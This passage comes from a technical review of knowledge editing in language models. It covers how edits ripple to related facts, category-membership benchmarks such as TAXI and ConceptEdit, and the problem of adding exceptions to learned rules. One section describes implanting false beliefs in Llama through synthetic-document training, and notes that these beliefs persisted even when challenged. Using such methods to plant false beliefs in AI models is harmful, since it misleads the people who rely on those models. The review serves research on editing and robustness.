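Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a property of two facts that would predict whether an edit to one reaches the other. They proposed gradient similarity:

$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

Here $q_x$ and $a_x$ are the question and original answer for the fact to edit, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "United States". The related fact $y$ might be that he speaks English. The gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights $\theta$ to make an answer more likely, so the score is high when the same change would make both answers more likely.

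A short calculation shows why this should matter. If fine-tuning takes a small step of size $\eta$ to make $a_x$ more likely, then the log-probability of $a_y$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\; \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y).$$

Facts with similar gradients therefore change together, and facts with perpendicular gradients don't affect each other. The formula doesn't account for whether one fact logically follows from the other.

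Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 (7B) with ROME and MEMIT, and found that gradient similarity correlated with successful ripple effects, with a correlation of up to 0.85. The data points formed two clusters, which they attributed to successful and unsuccessful edits, so the correlation may partly reflect the gap between the clusters. They acknowledge that the experiment can't show that similar gradients cause an edit to spread.

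They then examined three failures that are surprising if one expects edits to follow logic. Each followed an edit such as changing DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian.

- Negation: asked to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", the models still answered "Syria". The probability of this answer rose almost in step with that of the edited fact.
- Over-rippling: asked which language he speaks, a model often answered "Syria" instead of "Arabic".
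- Other languages: when Qin and colleagues edited a fact in Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, in one of its languages, the model often failed to give the new answer in the other.

The abstract associates all three failures with low gradient similarity. This fits the last case, where the scores were close to zero. But a fact and its negation had very high similarity, and the edit wrongly spread to the negation. In the language example, "Syria" was more similar to the edit than "Arabic" was. High similarity therefore predicts that an answer will change, whether or not it should.

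This is a serious limitation for a default rule with exceptions. "Penguins do not fly" shares most of its words with "penguins fly", and if the two also share gradients, an edit that strengthens one will tend to strengthen the other.

#### The same subject

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, studied damage from editing in models whose entire knowledge they controlled. They invented networks of facts with 200 entities and 50 relations, and trained small models with 6, 12 or 24 layers until the models recalled about 99% of the facts. Then they used ROME to change facts one at a time.

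Every model retained at least 99% of the facts that shared only the edited relation, but only 17% to 57% of the facts about the edited subject. Within each type of network, the 24-layer model retained the fewest facts about the edited subject.

The form of ROME's rank-one update, $\Delta W = \sigma u v^\top$, helps to explain the difference. For an input key $k$, the output of the edited module changes by

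$$\Delta W k = \sigma\,(v^\top k)\,u.$$

The change always points in the direction $u$, and only its size depends on the key. Because the key mainly represents the subject, the change is also large for any other question about that subject. In all six models, the measured change was larger for facts that shared the edited fact's subject than for facts that didn't, although the difference was small in the deepest models.

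In networks where a few entities had many connections, as in real knowledge, editing those entities did the most damage. This pattern disappeared when connections were spread evenly. "Bird" is highly connected in any realistic hierarchy, so editing whether birds fly might well damage the model's knowledge that they have wings and lay eggs.

*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a similar pattern for popular facts. Some correct answers became wrong at every distance from one to five links from the updated fact. RippleEdits covers only facts within two links, so it would miss the errors beyond that. Larger models also had more persistent errors at long range, whereas Cohen and colleagues had found that ROME's average score rose with model size.

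#### Overlapping representations

Gradients are expensive to compute for thousands of facts. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, proposed a cheaper predictor called CLaRE, which compares internal states:

$$\text{CLaRE}(i, j) = \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

The state $h_i$ comes from the last token of the subject's name in fact $i$, at the deepest of the layers that tracing experiments identify as important for recall. The calculation needs only a partial forward pass. On average, it was 2.74 times as fast as gradient similarity and used far less memory.

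Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts from three datasets. For each of three models, they took 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact, and measured how much five editing methods changed the model's output for the other fact. The size of the change had rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.92 with CLaRE's predictions and 0.31 to 0.69 with gradient similarity. The researchers chose the pairs to cover a wide range of changes, which probably makes both predictors look stronger than they would on random pairs.

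CLaRE predicts the size of a disturbance, not whether the new answer is right. It also distinguishes poorly between facts about the same subject. If two sentences both begin with "A cobra", a model that processes text from left to right has the same internal state after those words in both, so their score is 1 however they continue. CLaRE would therefore rate "A cobra is an animal" and "A cobra hisses" as equally exposed to an edit that makes cobras dogs, although only the second should change.

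CLaRE is still useful for deciding which facts to check. AlphaEdit protects a random sample of Wikipedia facts, and Baser and colleagues suggest protecting the facts most entangled with the edit instead. Someone would first have to remove from that set the facts that ought to change, which requires a theory of what the edit implies.

### Supplying the consequences

If a model doesn't infer the consequences of an edited fact, developers can work them out in advance and give them to the model as well. This may be a sensible way to update a model, but a model that has learned "sparrows do not fly" as a separate fact can repeat it without inferring it from "birds do not fly". A test of propagation therefore has to use consequences that the model wasn't given.

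#### Joint optimization

Huang and colleagues' method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), supplies the consequences. For each edit, logical rules and a language model generate a list of facts that should change with it, and a second list contains related facts that should stay the same. JNO then plans all the changes together before it alters any weights. Using the keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$ of ROME, it minimizes

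$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_i (1 + d_i)\,\|v_i - W k_i\|^2 \;+\; \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\|v_i - v_j\|^2.$$

The sums cover the edited fact and everything that should change with it. The first term favours values that produce the new answers $o_i^*$. The second limits the size of each change, more strictly when $d_i$ is high, meaning that the key closely resembles the key of a fact to preserve. The third keeps values close together when their keys are close, as measured by $s_{ij}$. If the planned values still don't produce the right answers, JNO skips the edit. On LLaMA3 (8B), it skipped 31 of 839 edits.

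One of their control experiments separates inference from supply, using the same procedure to write the changes into LLaMA3 each time.

| What the method received | Logical generalization | Reasoning | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact only | 58.5% | 39.1% | 43.8% |
| The edited fact and both lists, added directly | 61.6% | 43.9% | 46.5% |
| The same facts, planned jointly | 69.7% | 55.8% | 69.2% |

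Only the first row tests propagation. The lists alone helped little, so most of the improvement came from planning the changes together. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that holding back more of the dependent facts would better test whether the benefit extends to facts JNO never received.

Their experiment on MQuAKE comes closer to such a test. They sampled 200 cases and supplied every edited fact in each chain, but did not use the multi-hop questions for editing, so the model had to combine the facts itself. JNO scored 37.2%, compared with 34.0% for GLAME, an earlier method that uses an external knowledge graph to find associated changes. This is a relative gain of 9.4%, but only about six cases out of 200. The score is also lenient because it requires only that the new answer be more probable than the old one, and even with JNO, the old answer usually remained more probable.

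#### Writing the consequences into a graph

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EchoEdit*, supply the consequences when the model answers a question instead of during training. The method works in four steps:

1. Collect facts near the edited one from an external knowledge graph, and add related facts that the model can recall.
2. Have a language model write a rule for what the edit changes.
3. Apply the rule to the graph, replacing outdated facts, adding implied ones and removing those that seem irrelevant.
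4. Split the question into steps with a separate planning model, and use the updated graph to answer them.

Shi and colleagues report that EchoEdit clearly outperforms existing methods on MQuAKE and RippleEdits. The system as a whole does infer consequences, since a language model writes the rules. But it infers them in text, and the answering model then receives the results as input. EchoEdit's success therefore shows little about whether an edit spreads through a model's weights.

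The rules can also go wrong as default rules do. In one of the paper's examples, a graph wrongly lists Barack Obama's birthplace as Kenya. Correcting it to Hawaii triggers a rule that also changes his nationality and citizenship to American. This is correct for Obama, but people can have a nationality other than the one their birthplace suggests, so such a rule needs exceptions.

#### Training on documents

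Synthetic-document training falls between supplying an edited fact's consequences and leaving the model to infer them. *Believe It or Not* applied it to 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 (70B), including the claim that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, the researchers wrote a description of a world in which it was true and had a language model expand this into 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages so that Llama wouldn't bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

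The tests asked about consequences of the false fact without mentioning it. For the cake example, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at a given temperature. A second model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

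Models trained on the documents used the false facts in most of these settings, as did models given the fact in a carefully written prompt. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, even though the researchers gave it the whole description, split into single-sentence edits. Supplying more facts does not guarantee a coherent result if the method stores each one separately.

The description of each imagined world included "potential implications", so the documents supplied some of the consequences. The researchers included them partly to settle ambiguities. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of a year might change, or something else might keep it the same. The model probably had to infer other consequences. A model trained on the false law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. This is the best sign here that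 an edit to the weights can spread by itself, but the tests did not separate consequences that appeared in the documents from those that did not.

Trained models also usually kept the false fact when another model argued against it or when they were told to answer from first principles, whereas prompted models often gave it up. Prompting's advantage in RippleEdits is therefore limited to questions where the new fact isn't challenged.

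Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge remained fragile even after training on documents. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. "Birds do not fly" also contradicts basic knowledge, so a model might apply it to sparrows in one question and reject it in the next.

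## Does a member take on the properties of its new category?

When an edit changes a fact about a person or place, it is often unclear what else should change. The consequences are clearer when an edit moves a familiar thing into another familiar category, such as turning a cobra into a dog, because most people can list what dogs have in common. TAXI, a benchmark by Powell and colleagues, has 976 edits of this kind, covering 164 subjects (their word for members), 41 categories and 183 properties. The categories fall into six groups: animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments. Every edit moves a subject to another category in the same group, so a cobra can become a dog or a fish but not a trumpet.

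The editing method receives only the new category, as in "A Siamese is a kind of dog". A set of 9,168 multiple-choice questions then tests the subjects' properties. One question is what sound a Siamese makes, with the options "bark", "chirp", "meow" and "moo". The model is right if it gives "bark" the highest probability.

Let $P_{\text{old}}$ be the list of properties for the old category and $P_{\text{new}}$ the list for the new one. Consistency is the share of correct answers about properties in $P_{\text{new}} \setminus P_{\text{old}}$, which belong only to the new category. Invariance is the share of correct answers about properties in $P_{\text{new}} \cap P_{\text{old}}$, which belong to both. The published lists for the Siamese divide as follows.

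| Set | Properties | Correct result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P_{\text{new}} \setminus P_{\text{old}}$ (dogs only) | Barks, likes to fetch, baby is a puppy, is a mammal | The Siamese gains them | Consistency |
| $P_{\text{new}} \cap P_{\text{old}}$ (both) | Has fur, has four legs, walks, born in a litter, is domesticated, kept as a pet | They stay | Invariance |
| $P_{\text{old}} \setminus P_{\text{new}}$ (cats only) | Meows, likes to chase, baby is a kitten, has claws, eats meat | The Siamese loses them | None |

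Neither score directly covers the properties that the subject should lose, which matter only as wrong options in questions about the new ones. The property lists are also a little imprecise. Cats and dogs are both mammals and both have claws, so a strict reasoner would expect fewer changes than the lists imply.

### What the scores show

Powell and colleagues edited Llama-2 (7B) with fine-tuning and ROME, and tried putting the edit in the prompt ("Imagine that a Siamese was a kind of dog"). For comparison, 19 people answered 100 questions each.

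| Score | No edit | Fine-tuning | ROME | Edit in the prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | – |
| Consistency | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Consistency, typical subjects | 13% | 22% | 40% | 47% | 86% |
| Consistency, atypical subjects | 15% | 25% | 45% | 48% | 87% |
| Invariance | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

Fine-tuning nearly always changed the category, but its consistency was 23%, no better than chance (roughly 25%). The unedited model scored 14%, well below chance, because it preferred the old properties, which were correct before the edit. The increase may therefore mean only that fine-tuning made "meow" less likely, without making "bark" the usual answer.

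ROME and prompting both changed some of the properties that should follow from the new category. Unlike RippleEdits, TAXI also counts failed edits, which lowers ROME's score. If ROME's failed edits left consistency at the original 14%, its successful edits must have averaged about 51%, slightly more than prompting. Even so, about half of the properties that should have changed did not.

High invariance is weak evidence of a good edit, because a model unaffected by the edit will still answer that a Siamese has fur. The unedited model scored 78%. Fine-tuning and ROME both scored slightly lower, so they damaged a few shared properties, and their scores are no evidence that the edited models infer which properties carry over. Prompting did raise invariance, perhaps because the word "dog" in the prompt made the model more likely to answer with properties of dogs. The cobra edit has no invariance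 questions, because snakes and dogs have no listed properties in common.

Powell and colleagues report that atypical subjects are slightly easier to edit than typical ones. "Atypical" here means rarely mentioned rather than different from the rest of the category. Typical names, such as Labrador, appeared about ten times as often as atypical ones, such as Pekingese, in a large sample of web text and other documents. ROME's consistency was five points higher for atypical subjects, but the unedited model already had a gap of two points. With prompting, the gap was one point. The result fits the finding of Cohen and colleagues that some edits spread less well for popular subjects, but it is not evidence about exceptions such as penguins.

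The human score shows that people can solve the task, though the comparison favours them somewhat. Their instructions explained that a thing inherits the properties of its new category and gave the example of a parrot that becomes a fish. The model received only the sentence beginning "Imagine that".

Prompting may have scored modestly in part because the model is weak at this kind of inference. *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (2024) tested whether examples and instructions help models apply the properties of a known concept to a new one. Many models relied on shallow patterns in the prompt. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 (9B) also did so to some extent, but they scored well above chance, especially when given instructions. Instruction-tuned models were generally more robust. A prompt that stated the rule of inheritance might therefore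 have helped in TAXI too.

Reversed questions gave very different results. For example, after an edit that makes a Labrador a cow, the model had to complete a sentence such as "One type of cow is a". It answered such questions correctly 5% of the time with fine-tuning, 10% with ROME and 100% with prompting. Powell and colleagues doubt that the perfect score means much, because the prompt has just mentioned the Labrador and the model may be repeating the name. They suggest that the same effect may have helped prompting in RippleEdits.

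TAXI's scores come from one model released in 2023, but AlphaEdit's poor results on a much larger Llama in *Believe It or Not* suggest that the problem is not limited to small models. Nearly all of TAXI's edits are blatantly false, and the models in *Believe It or Not* were much less likely to act on blatantly false facts. A realistic reclassification, such as moving a fungus to a different family, might propagate better.

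### Do the higher categories follow?

TAXI keeps every subject within its group, so it cannot show whether moving a subject also changes its higher-level categories. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, using chains such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. (The links between places mean "is part of"; their other tests, on people, organizations, organisms and research topics, use ordinary category links.) They changed the model's internal states while it answered, without changing its weights. This is not strictly a knowledge edit, since the model returns to its old answers when the intervention stops. But the experiment does show whether a model's internal states contain a hierarchy that an editing method could use.

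Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, first learns how the model gets from an item to its parent, the category directly above it. Take the sentence "Tokyo is part of Japan". Let $s$ be the internal state at "Tokyo" in an earlier layer, and $o$ the state at "Japan" in a later one. The method approximates the step from one to the other as

$$o \approx Ws + b.$$

To find $W$, the researchers calculated how small changes in $s$ would affect $o$ and averaged the results over eight examples. They then ran the map backwards. Applying an approximate inverse, $W^{\dagger}$, to $o - b$ gives a direction in the space where the model represents cities. The average of these directions over many Japanese places, scaled to length one, is $v_{\text{Japan}}$, which works as a marker for "part of Japan". To move Tokyo to France, the method subtracts one marker and adds the other:

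$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\,\|h\|\,(v_{\text{France}} - v_{\text{Japan}}).$$

Here $h$ is the state at the last token of "Tokyo", and $\beta$ sets the strength of the push. The method makes this change at every layer. Averaged over the five domains, Llama 3.1 (8B) rated the new parent above the old one 56% of the time. Random pushes of the same size succeeded 0.1% of the time, so the effect depends on the direction of the push.

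If Tokyo moves from Japan to France, its region should become Western Europe and its continent Europe. If it moves to China, the region and continent should stay the same. Sakata and colleagues applied only the push toward the new country, then asked the model about each level separately. The table gives the results of Llama 3.1 (8B) for 361 places, with Tokyo as the example.

| Tokyo's new country | Country | Region | Continent |
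|---|---|---|---|
| China (same region) | Changes: 42% | Stays: 85% | Stays: 85% |
| Turkey (same continent) | Changes: 32% | Changes: 55% | Stays: 85% |
| France (another continent) | Changes: 30% | Changes: 56% | Changes: 63% |

The higher levels often changed to match. In one successful case, the push moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, and the model then rated Northern Africa above Western Asia, and Africa above Asia, as the city's location.

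But in the last row, the continent changed about twice as often as the country, although the researchers set out to change the country. If the change in continent had followed from the model placing Tokyo in France, the continent should seldom have changed without the country. The marker for France may encode a good deal of "European" as well as "French", so that the push changes the continent directly. Sakata and colleagues do not claim that the change passes through each level in turn, or that any single item's whole chain changes.

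The 85% scores should be read with the same caution as invariance in TAXI. A cruder method that used the average state of each country's places as its marker kept the shared levels slightly more often, 86% to 87% of the time, because it changed less overall. Where all three levels should have changed, it succeeded for only 12% of countries, 28% of regions and 35% of continents. A change counted as a success if the new label outscored the old one, even when a third label scored higher than both.

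Results varied a great deal with the domain and the model.

| Model and domain | Direct parent changes | Next level up changes | Third level changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), organisms | 84% | 98% | – |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), locations | 30% | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), research topics | 0% | 13% | 17% |
| Qwen3 (14B), organisms | 2% | 80% | – |
| Qwen3 (14B), locations | 2% | 45% | 51% |

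These rows all describe moves in which every level tested should have changed. The organism results are the closest to an edit about cobras and dogs, but they cover only about 50 items per model. For Qwen3 (14B), the method identified an item's correct parent from the model's internal state 74% of the time, averaged over the five domains, but steered the model to a new parent only 35% of the time. Evidently, a model can hold information about a category in a form that its answers don't depend on, or at least not at the place where the method intervenes.

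There also seems to be no single "is a kind of" mechanism for an editor to adjust. When the researchers fitted one map for all five domains instead of separate ones, success at steering Llama 3.1 fell from 56% to 36%. Applying the push for one pair of parents to an item that belonged to neither also made 21% of previously correct answers wrong. Sakata and colleagues asked only about higher categories, so their experiment does not show whether a model that places Tokyo in France would also say that its residents speak French, which would be the counterpart of saying that a cobra barks.

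### How categories form, and how old ones interfere

TAXI's low consistency may occur because the model's existing knowledge of a subject competes with the new category. *Latent Taxonomies* examined this competition under controlled conditions by teaching models categories of invented words.

The researchers arranged eight invented creatures in a tree with three levels of categories. Creatures in the same category shared properties, but no sentence ever named a category or said that a creature belonged to one. They mixed these sentences into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. One creature also had an extra property, $P$, which the training text never mentioned for its closest relative, $E$. Each of the six other creatures had an extra property of its own, $C_1$ to $C_6$. The test was whether the model would extend $P$ to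 $E$ more readily than the others:

$$\text{induction advantage} = \log p(P \mid E) - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} \log p(C_i \mid E).$$

The advantage grew during training, even though the models were only learning to predict the next token. It disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties, so the models must have been using them to group the creatures. In OLMo 2 (1B), a clustering program recovered the entire tree from the model's internal states. However, both the facts and the tendency to generalize from them faded within a few hundred training steps once training no longer included the invented sentences.

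Models with more ordinary training acquired the tendency more strongly, but larger models trained on the same amount of data acquired it less strongly. Larger models also memorized the individual facts faster. The researchers suggest that a small model saves capacity by grouping the creatures, while a large one can store each fact separately. If so, larger models may store more of the copies that an edit to a general rule fails to change. The result may not apply to models in general use, because developers usually train larger models on more data.

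In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on one tree and then on another that regrouped the same creatures and gave them new properties. The old grouping gradually faded, as it should. But the models generalized worse within the new groups than models that had learned only the second tree. The researchers attribute this to traces of the earlier categories in the models' representations of each creature.

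The model had trained on the invented creatures' first categories for only a few thousand steps, and it then trained for thousands more on the second tree, which included a full set of new properties. Given this evidence, we would expect low consistency from an edit like "a cobra is a kind of dog", because a single sentence has to overcome far more old knowledge.

Models also have trouble with members that are entirely new, so old knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) took a hierarchy of 110 real categories and replaced its words with invented ones, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on about 2,200 short articles describing this hierarchy. For some categories, the articles gave only the name of the parent. The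 model had to infer everything else, as with the cobra in TAXI, but it had no earlier knowledge of the category that could interfere.

These questions remained very hard after fine-tuning. Putting the articles in the prompt helped a lot with other inferences, such as reversing a statement, but hardly helped with these. The wrong options were real properties of other categories, so the model couldn't find the answer just from which words usually appear together. This makes the test stricter than TAXI, where the word "dog" alone may make "bark" more likely.

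Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning in general by having a model read the articles and write out what followed from them, then adding these inferences to the training data. This also supplies the consequences instead of getting the edit to spread.

Prompts can also override categories that a model has learned in training. *Latent Taxonomies* tested two models, each with about a billion parameters, on prompts that grouped the creatures differently from their training data. As more examples were added to the prompt, the models' inferences came to follow it. In TAXI, where the prompt contained only one sentence, prompting beat ROME by just four points.

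### Adding an exception

None of these experiments includes exceptions. TAXI's birds are the sparrow, canary, woodpecker and partridge, all of which fly. The trees in *Latent Taxonomies* have no exceptions either, and those in the steering experiment give every item exactly one parent. A model that copied every property of the new category to every member could therefore score perfectly on TAXI, but it would incorrectly predict that penguins fly.

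Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can learn a rule and later accept an exception without losing the rule. Their categories were groups of numbers up to 1,000, and labels took the place of properties. Seven models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families first learned that even numbers are "positive", multiples of three are "negative" and multiples of five are "positive". These groups did not overlap, and the examples left out all multiples of four. The models then learned that multiples of four are "negative", while the training data repeated examples from the other three groups with their original labels.

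In the first stage, the models generally extended the rule for even numbers to multiples of four, as they should, since a subconcept should inherit from a general concept. In the second, most of them learned the exception but became less accurate on the remaining even numbers, which should have kept their label. This accuracy recovered only partly with further training. Accuracy on multiples of five, which were also labeled "positive", fell less. The damage was therefore concentrated in the category that contained the exception, and a general drift toward answering "negative" does not fully explain it. Full fine-tuning, LoRA, and adding exceptions to a prompt without any training all had this effect.

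Park and Choi explain the pattern by supposing that a model handles all members of a category with one shared component. Suppose this component contributes $a(x)\,\phi$ to the internal state for a number $x$, where $\phi$ is the same for the whole category and $a(x)$ is how strongly $x$ activates it. If 14 and 16 activate it to within $\epsilon_1$ of each other before the exception and $\epsilon_2$ after it, then the changes in its contribution to the two numbers, $\Delta v$, can differ by at most

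$$\|\Delta v(14) - \Delta v(16)\| \le \epsilon_2\|\phi_2\| + \epsilon_1\|\phi_1\|.$$

As long as the two numbers share the component almost equally, training that changes the answer for 16 will tend to change it for 14 as well. To learn the exception without affecting 14, the model has to stop treating the two alike, for example by routing multiples of four through a different component. The sharing that lets a subconcept inherit a rule also makes it harder to exempt the subconcept later.

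The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Park and Choi measured only the models' answers and did not look for the shared component. Their task may also exaggerate the problem. A model has to do a little arithmetic to tell 14 from 16 by divisibility, but penguins and sparrows have different names, and the model already knows many differences between them.

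## Does an edit to a general concept reach its subconcepts?

An edit to a general concept could do more harm than moving one member to a new category, as TAXI does, because a mistake could spread to everything beneath the concept. Only a few experiments have edited general concepts directly, and most did not test whether subconcepts inherit the change.

### Redefining a concept

ConceptEdit, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, contains 452 concepts and 8,767 instances (their word for members). The concepts come from DBpedia, a public database that arranges them in a tree, and fall into 22 broad groups called superclasses. Each edit gives one concept the definition of another, taken either from the same superclass or from a different one. For example, one edit gives "military person" the definition of "jockey", which is in the same superclass, and another gives it the definition of "settlement",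 which is in a different one.

Wang and colleagues added two scores to the usual ones. One, Concept Consistency, compares the definition the edited model writes with the old and new definitions. GPT-4 scores the model's definition 1 if it is closer to the new one, −1 if closer to the old one, and 0 if it resembles neither. GPT-4 and a human judge disagreed on three of the 50 cases checked.

Instance Change measures whether members leave the redefined concept. The model answers a question such as whether Victoria University Press belongs to the category "publisher", once before the edit and once after it. If $I$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the score is the average over the tested members $t$ of

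$$I_{\text{before}}(t \in C) - I_{\text{after}}(t \in C^*),$$

where $C$ is the original concept and $C^*$ the redefined one. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2 (7B). The first three scores are for definitions from the same superclass.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Instance Change, same superclass | Instance Change, different superclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 89.6% | 84.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
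| ROME | 92.5% | 70.9% | 92.8% | 32.7% | 34.5% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 78.5% | 89.9% | 30.8% | 35.6% |
| New definition in the prompt | 89.2% | 87.4% | 76.9% | 3.8% | 2.2% |

Fine-tuning scored 100% on reliability but changed almost no memberships. The model usually wrote the new definition even without teacher forcing, so teacher forcing alone doesn't explain the perfect score. GPT-4 judged 366 of the fine-tuned model's definitions closer to the new one and 71 closer to the old one. After the edit to "publisher", for example, the model gave the new definition but still classified the same companies as publishers.

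ROME and MEMIT changed about a third of the memberships. All the Instance Change scores are multiples of 1/452, which suggests that Wang and colleagues tested one member per concept instead of all 8,767 members. If so, fine-tuning changed three answers and ROME changed 148 for definitions from the same superclass.

The ranking of methods also depends on the model. In GPT-J, fine-tuning changed the most memberships (19% to 22%), but it also changed about 40% of the definitions of unrelated concepts. In Mistral 7B, fine-tuning changed no memberships and ROME changed about 11%.

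#### Inheritance or disturbance?

A model can change its answer without applying the new definition. Instance Change counts every move from "yes" to "no" as a success, whether or not the member fits the new definition. If "hotel" were given the definition of "skyscraper", "very tall building", small hotels should leave the category and tall ones should stay, but a model that removed them all would get the highest score. The benchmark also doesn't test whether new members join a category, such as whether jockeys count as military persons after that concept is edited.

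The score is also a net figure, so members the model starts accepting after an edit cancel out members it stops accepting. GPT-J scored −18% with the new definition in the prompt because it accepted more members after the edit than before. Wang and colleagues attribute this to gaps in GPT-J's knowledge, since it had failed to recognize some of the members before the edit.

Comparing the two kinds of swap provides a weak check. A definition from a different superclass should exclude more of the old members, because the two concepts have less in common. In LLaMA-2, ROME and MEMIT did change more memberships after swaps to a different superclass, but only by 1.8 and 4.9 percentage points. ROME's high locality score suggests that it didn't damage the model generally. But that score covers only definitions of other concepts, so it would not detect a model that had started to answer "no" to membership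 questions about "publisher" regardless of the company.

Such a disturbance is plausible because ROME attaches the change to the edited word, and the membership question contains that word. Instance Change is therefore an easier test than asking about sparrows after an edit to "bird".

A deeper problem is that the edit has two reasonable interpretations. The dataset lists Earle Wheeler, an American general, as a military person. After "military person" is given the definition of "jockey", a model could stop classifying Wheeler as a military person, because the term now means something else. It could also keep classifying him as one and predict that he rides racehorses. The second response follows from inheritance. In the earlier table of expected outcomes, sparrows remain birds when "birds fly" is reversed, but whether they fly changes. Instance Change gives credit only for the first response.

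The fine-tuned LLaMA-2 could therefore have kept the concept's members and applied the new property to them. This seems unlikely, because fine-tuning seldom propagated an edit's consequences in other experiments, but ConceptEdit doesn't test the members' properties, so it can't rule this out. The same ambiguity may help explain why prompting did so poorly here, although it beat ROME in most of the RippleEdits comparisons. The statement that military persons ride racehorses doesn't clearly imply that a general is no longer a military person.

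The prompt may also have interfered with some edits. It included two solved examples, one in which a company called FrancoAngeli is labeled a publisher. This example contradicted the edit when "publisher" was the edited concept. The data has some odd entries too, such as a civil war listed as a member of "military person".

Wang and colleagues also traced where LLaMA-2 processes the link between a member and its concept, using the same noise-and-restore method as Meng and colleagues. In the first ten layers, the model's answers to membership questions depended heavily on attention, the part of each layer that moves information between words. ROME and MEMIT edit feed-forward modules rather than attention, which might explain why they change definitions more reliably than memberships. But the tracing covered only the concepts "publisher" and "school", and ROME and MEMIT still changed far more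 memberships in LLaMA-2 than fine-tuning did.

### Are general concepts harder to edit?

If many of a model's beliefs depend on a general concept, that concept might be harder to edit. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, tested this with 99 concept chains, such as British Shorthair, cat, animal. For each chain, they made one specific edit ("a British Shorthair is a kind of dog") and one abstract edit ("a cat is a kind of plant"). They applied fine-tuning, LoRA, ROME and MEMIT to GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

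They measured how improbable the new statement was before and after each edit, using

$$-\log P(o^* \mid s, r),$$

where $s$ is the subject, $r$ the relation "is a kind of" and $o^*$ the new category. They call the value before the edit perplexingness and the value afterwards ineffectiveness.

Abstract edits were more perplexing on average for all three models. More perplexing edits tended to be less effective in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and method. On 2,000 ordinary factual edits, the same relationship held in all 12, with correlations ranging in strength from 0.06 to 0.64.

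Even so, abstract edits were significantly less effective only for MEMIT on both GPT-2 models and for ROME on GPT-2 XL. The MEMIT results are strong, but ROME's p-value of 0.029 could easily arise by chance among 12 tests. GPT-J showed no significant difference with any method. The same edits also had lower perplexity under GPT-J than under the GPT-2 models.

Fine-tuning and LoRA may even have worked slightly better on abstract edits. Ge and colleagues describe one-sided tests, in which a p-value close to 1 suggests a difference in the opposite direction from the one expected. These two methods had p-values between 0.958 and 0.989 on the GPT-2 models. The paper's conclusion that abstract concepts are harder to edit is therefore too broad, because it holds clearly for only one method on two closely related models.

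The comparison also mixes the level of the concept with the size of the change. Turning a British Shorthair into a dog is a smaller change than turning a cat into a plant, because a dog is still an animal. In ConceptEdit, which partly separates the two, edited models wrote the new definition more often when it came from the same superclass, but success differed little between concepts in the middle of the hierarchy and those at the bottom. This suggests that the distance between the old and new categories matters more than how general the edited concept is.

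Ge and colleagues suggest that abstract edits should be harder because changing what a cat is also implies changing what a British Shorthair is. But they acknowledge that common editing methods usually leave such dependent facts unchanged. Their experiment measured only the probability of the edited statement, so it does not show whether a model edited to classify cats as plants would also classify British Shorthairs as plants.

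### Editing and unlearning at three levels

KnowledgeSmith covers many more models than either of these studies. Luo and colleagues tested 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. They used AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning, with 1 to 10,000 training examples, and applied each method at the root, intermediate and leaf levels.

In the published examples, these levels are mostly more and less general questions about the same fact, so they are not quite a concept hierarchy. For the discovery of the DNA double helix in 1953, a root question is what the double helix is, an intermediate question is how it changed molecular biology, and a leaf question is when it was discovered or how it affected medicine. The other main examples are the Phillips curve in economics, the American Declaration of Independence and general relativity.

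Luo and colleagues conclude that editing tends to spread too far and unlearning tends not to spread far enough. They classified the failures in models' answers to open-ended questions, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Failure | Example | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-forgetting | The double helix still dates from 1953 after a change to 1955 | 20% | 35% |
| Over-spreading | The year of RNA's discovery changes too | 35% | 15% |
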